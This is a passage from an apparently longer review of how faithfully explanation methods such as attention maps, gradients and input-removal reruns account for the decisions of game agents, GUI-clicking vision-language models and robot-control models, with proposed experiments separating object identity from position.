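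The proper test is to change objects in the game and check whether the high-scoring slots are those whose objects affect the agent's decision. None of the studies described here does this. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects directly from the game's memory instead of using learnt slots. With learnt slots, a researcher would also have to check that slot 3 still holds the ghost after the ghost has moved. If the ghost ends up in slot 5, comparing slot 3's scores before and after the move would not show how the ghost's score had changed.

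### The missing experiment

The studies above change objects' types or positions, and some compare explanation methods, but none scores the same methods on the same agent separately for each kind of change. This would be fairly easy with object-centric agents, because type and position are separate entries in their input.

A researcher could take a trained agent that receives absolute positions, along with a few hundred situations from its games. For each object, they would change the type, leaving the object in place, and record how much the action values change. Then they would restore the type, move the object a fixed distance, and record the change again. Agents often receive several recent frames or a velocity, so the object has to move in all the frames, or it will seem to have jumped. These measurements give the true effects of each object's type and position. Each explanation method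 would then assign an importance to the type and the position of every object. It would get one score for how well its type importances match the true effects of type, and another for how well its position importances match the true effects of position.

Changes of type and changes of position need to affect the action values about equally. If a typical change of type alters the values by 5 and a typical move alters them by 0.1, the second list will be mostly noise and every method will seem worse at position. Moving the objects farther would fix this. Health, as in the game with tanks and forts, could serve as a control, as a person's age would for a detector, because it is a continuous number that isn't a position.

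Gradient methods might even do better on position than on type. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and objects in a game can move by small amounts. Types are usually coded as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the gradient for a type describes the effect of making a ghost very slightly more like a fruit, which never happens in the game. The agent could respond quite differently to a complete switch from ghost to fruit. If the experiment came out this way, explanations of these agents would be more faithful about where an object is than about what it is.

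## Vision-language models that choose a click or a movement

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and usually answers in text. Given a screenshot and the instruction "save the file", it can describe the Save button or specify a point to click. One network produces both answers, so these models seem useful for comparing explanations of an object's identity with explanations of its position. How well the comparison works depends on how the model specifies the point.

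### A point written in digits

Most models write the point as text, so the output is discrete. *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026) uses three digits for each axis, in thousandths of the image's width or height, so 143 means 14.3% of the way across. The model generates one digit at a time. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.9, then "4" a probability of 0.8 and "3" a probability of 0.5, the probability of 143 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

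Search methods for these models can explain the probability of the first token of the answer, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* does. That token is the whole answer when the answer is "yes" or "no", but the method is awkward for numbers. If the answer is 412, the first token is only the "4", which places the click between 400 and 499.

The first digit is also a poor guide to distance. It changes if the click moves from 400 to 399, but not if it moves from 412 to 498. Adding up the log probabilities of all three digits doesn't solve this, because an error in the hundreds then counts no more than an error in the units. (The models themselves may have trouble with this too. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-Token*, try to improve accuracy by giving every combination of axis, decimal place and digit its own token.)

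Explaining the whole distribution of possible positions would be better. A three-digit position on one axis has 111 possible beginnings before its last digit, counting the empty one, the 10 single digits and the 100 pairs. *Small Vision-Language Models* computes the next-digit probabilities after all of these in a single pass, which gives the probability of every value from 000 to 999. The paper uses these probabilities to make decisions, but a researcher could also use them to explain the average position or the probability that the click falls within the button's width. The average would barely change with the move from 400 to 399 but would change a lot with the move from 412 to 498.

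### When the heat map is the click

Some models select a patch of the screenshot instead of writing digits. *GUI-Actor* (2025) puts a special token where the coordinates would go, and an added module compares this token with every patch:

aᵢ = exp(z·zᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ/√d)

Here z is a list of d numbers computed from the special token, zᵢ is the corresponding list for patch i, and aᵢ is that patch's share of the attention. In the basic version, the model clicks on the patch with the largest share. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) does something similar with the model's existing attention.

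The resulting heat map matches the click perfectly, but only because the model uses the map to choose where to click. A classifier's list of class probabilities matches its label for the same reason, and the list doesn't explain the label. The map shows which other patches scored nearly as high as the chosen one, but not what evidence gave the chosen patch the highest score.

Suppose GUI-Actor is told to tick "Remember me". Its map marks the empty checkbox, although the words that identify the box are to the right. The model mixes information between patches before it compares them with the special token, so the highest-scoring patch can contain information from other patches. To find out whether the words affected the click, a researcher would have to change them and see whether the click moved.

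In these models, a pointing-game score for the map is the model's accuracy. In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this type to keep its attention off the background and near the centre of the target. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens, was 52.5%, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor. They examined 182 clicks that GUI-Actor got wrong and their model got right. GUI-Actor's attention had strayed to the background in 92 of them and had failed to distinguish the target's centre from its edges in 65. For the tumour classifiers, more heat on the tumour didn't reliably mean a more faithful map, and here a map that strays onto the background accurately shows where the model went wrong.

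The map may no longer match the click when the model adds a further step. GUI-Actor has an optional verifier, a second model that checks up to 20 of the highest-ranked patches in turn and accepts the first one that passes its check, so the click may not be at the brightest patch. *GUI-JEV* (2026) picks a patch by attention and then uses a separate part of the network to choose one of 64 positions inside it. *MolmoPoint* (2026) narrows the position with two extra tokens. A map of the patches leaves out these last steps, which could matter for a small icon.

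### Finding the button and missing it

When a model writes a click's coordinates as digits, its attention map is separate from its answer and can point to a different place. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured attention from the last word of the instruction to the image and checked whether its peak fell on the right element. On a benchmark of 1,272 instructions, Gemma-3-12B's written clicks were right 9.6% of the time, while the attention peak at one chosen layer was right 29.0% of the time.

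The peak was right in at least one layer in 47.6% of cases, but that measure is generous because each layer is another chance to be right. The small image-text model SigLIP scored 24.9% on it and only 2.1% at its chosen layer.

In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in Qwen3-VL-4B. They averaged the words of the instruction into a single query, measured how strongly each part of the screenshot responded to it in an intermediate layer, and selected the regions with the strongest response.

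| | UI-Vision | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Target among the five strongest regions | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| Final click correct | 24.9% | 53.1% |

On UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop software, the five regions included the target in 85.1% of cases, but the click hit it in only 24.9%. So in at least 60% of cases, the click missed a target that was among the regions. Someone who checked whether the map highlighted the right button would often have wrongly concluded that the click was correct.

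The comparison favours the map, however, because it counts five regions of the map but only one click. With only the strongest region, the map covered the target at best 69.0% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. The model's clicks were right about 50% of the time on average in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, which probably used the same four benchmarks. The average gap is therefore closer to 20 points than 60. A region is also more likely to overlap the target than a single point is to land on it, and the accuracy figure counts a click just outside the button as a miss.

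A map like this seems better at showing which element the model has matched to the instruction than where it will click. Liu and colleagues computed it from the words of the instruction, not the digits of the answer. By the final layer, the map's strongest region covered the target only 14.0% of the time. They conclude that the model finds the target, then loses much of the evidence for it before writing the coordinates.

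Models may also have trouble converting a location into coordinates. Li and colleagues drew a numbered 8 by 8 grid over each screenshot and asked for the cells that contained the target, then zoomed in and asked again. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the first benchmark, rose from 11.7% to 95.2%. The zoom probably accounts for part of the gain. The original prompt also asked for coordinates in pixels, so a model that normally uses another scale could locate the target correctly but give the wrong numbers.

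### Turning up the attention

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the strongest regions affect the click. They added 5.5 to the attention scores of the image parts inside the selected region and subtracted 5.5 from all the others. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores, so this raised the region's weight relative to the rest by a factor of e¹¹, or about 60,000. Accuracy improved on all four benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen image parts gave little benefit at best and lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points.

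This is causal evidence that the model can use what is in those regions to choose where to click, but weaker evidence that attention to them determined the original clicks. The change also suppressed everything outside the selected region, so the gain may have come from removing distractions.

Boosting a random scatter of image parts should usually suppress most of the target, yet accuracy hardly fell. If the click depended heavily on the attention weights that the boost changed, accuracy should have fallen sharply. Information about the target may reach the digits by other routes, for example because earlier layers have already copied it out of the target's patches.

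A more direct test would be to boost attention to the region around a different button and see whether the click moves there. If it did, the attention would have control over the click. If not, the map would be a poor explanation of the click, however well it overlapped with the target.

### Descriptions and clicks from the same model

No study seems to have used the same method to explain both a description and a coordinate from the same model. Without that comparison, the poor match between attention and clicks can't show that locations are harder to explain than descriptions, because attention also explains descriptions poorly. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites earlier findings that attention is often unfaithful and that researchers can alter it without affecting a model's predictions.

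Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, measured the problem for image captions. They removed or restored the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest and recorded the likelihood of the model's own caption, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the full image 100. These are results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Method | Pixels removed (lower is better) | Pixels restored (higher is better) |
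|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 28.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, adapted to attention | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

Saliency-R1 adds up how much each part of the image contributes directly to the score of each word. It uses both the attention weights and the information they carry, and it does much better than the weights alone. Gong and colleagues didn't test it on coordinates.

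*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) uses one search method to explain both image captions and answers to questions about images. The method's lead over other methods was generally smaller for the answers. The paper attributes this to the answers relying on reasoning and language habits as well as the image. So an explanation method can work differently on two kinds of text output even when neither is a location.

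*Where Not to Learn* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It applies one approach to both image classification and clicks, but uses a different model for each. According to the paper, standard classifier methods don't transfer directly to an agent that writes out its reasoning and then an action, because those methods need a single class score, an input gradient or a chosen feature map.

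A map can already help correct a model's answers to simple questions about what is in a picture. *A Good Initialization* searches for a small set of regions that supports a wrong answer, such as "yes" when the object is absent. A single mask based on that set corrected 94.4% of the errors tested in one model and 96.0% in another. Researchers could try the same with wrong clicks by masking the regions behind the error and checking whether the click moves to the correct button.

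For a fair comparison, researchers could ask the same model to name a marked button and, separately, to click on the button with that name. They would use the same screenshots and masks for both tasks, explaining the probability of the right name in the first and the total probability of a click inside the button in the second. Also asking the model for a numbered grid cell would help separate the difficulty of finding the button from that of writing coordinates.

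### Removing an input and rerunning the task

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction, often with readings of the robot's posture, and outputs movements. As with game-playing agents, each movement changes the images the model receives next, so an input that hardly affects the next movement may still determine whether the task succeeds.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, therefore rerun the whole task after removing an input. They used the model OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks. Its inputs are an outside camera, a camera on the robot's wrist, the posture readings and the instruction. For each task, the method works as follows:

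1. Record a successful run and divide it into phases at points where the robot's movements change.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks.
3. To remove a block, replace that input during that phase with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction.
4. Start with every block removed and restore them one at a time in random order, running the task from the beginning after each step. Credit each block with the change in success when it is restored.
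5. Repeat with 128 random orders and average the credits.

With 20 blocks, this takes 2,688 runs per task. During each run, the cameras show the consequences of the robot's altered movements, not images stored from the successful run.

To test the rankings, Kim and Park removed the top one to five blocks and measured how much success was lost, then kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. A higher deletion score is better here, unlike in the usual test.

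| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Remove one block and rerun | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random ranking | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA beat immediate action sensitivity on both tests by statistically clear margins. Most of the gain on deletion may come from rerunning the task, because a simpler method that removes one block at a time also reruns it and scored nearly as well. Both methods that rerun the task also rank blocks by their effect on success, which is what the test measures, while immediate action sensitivity ranks them by their effect on the immediate action.

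The insertion scores are low because the test keeps at most five input blocks. In a task with five phases, that is at most one per phase on average, and a failure in any phase can ruin the task. Kim and Park use these scores only to compare rankings. IMPACT-VLA is much better at finding inputs the robot needs than at finding a small set that is enough to complete the task.

A large change in the arm's path doesn't always decide whether the task succeeds. Kim and Park looked at pairs of model blocks that seemed to carry overlapping information, in cases where removing the earlier block had pushed the arm off course. Averaged over tasks, the later block helped preserve success in 62.5% of these pairs without bringing the arm back towards its original path. A good explanation of the arm's position could therefore be a poor explanation of the task's success, and vice versa.

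IMPACT-VLA can't show whether the robot relied on what an object was or where it was, because it removes a whole camera view at a time, which hides both.

### A change that attention doesn't show

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *STAR* that hiding the target object in a robot's view affected the middle layers of the model π0.5 more than its late layers, where the model forms its action. STAR blends each late layer's update with a running average of updates from the preceding late layers, to carry information about the object forward. It doesn't retrain the model or edit its attention maps.

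With STAR, hiding the target changed the model's internal state at layer 18 by 8.7%, compared with 5.6% without STAR. Hiding background areas of similar size had less effect. A larger share of the action's gradient also fell on the target in all five groups of test tasks. Yet the attention maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the target barely changed, so comparing only the attention maps would have missed the change.

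The gradient result measures only how each pixel affects the size of the planned movement along its current direction, so a pixel that only turns the movement left or right gets no importance. Bin Zaqy and Bent's gaze maps, by contrast, keep the arrow's direction and ignore its length.

More gradient on the target also didn't come with better performance when objects were rearranged. With STAR, π0.5's success rate on those tasks went from 9.2% to 7.2%, a difference small enough to be chance, while its rate on tasks with changed goals or target objects rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. To test whether the robot uses the target's position, researchers could move the target slightly, record how the direction of the robot's movement changes, and check whether a gradient of that direction predicts the change.
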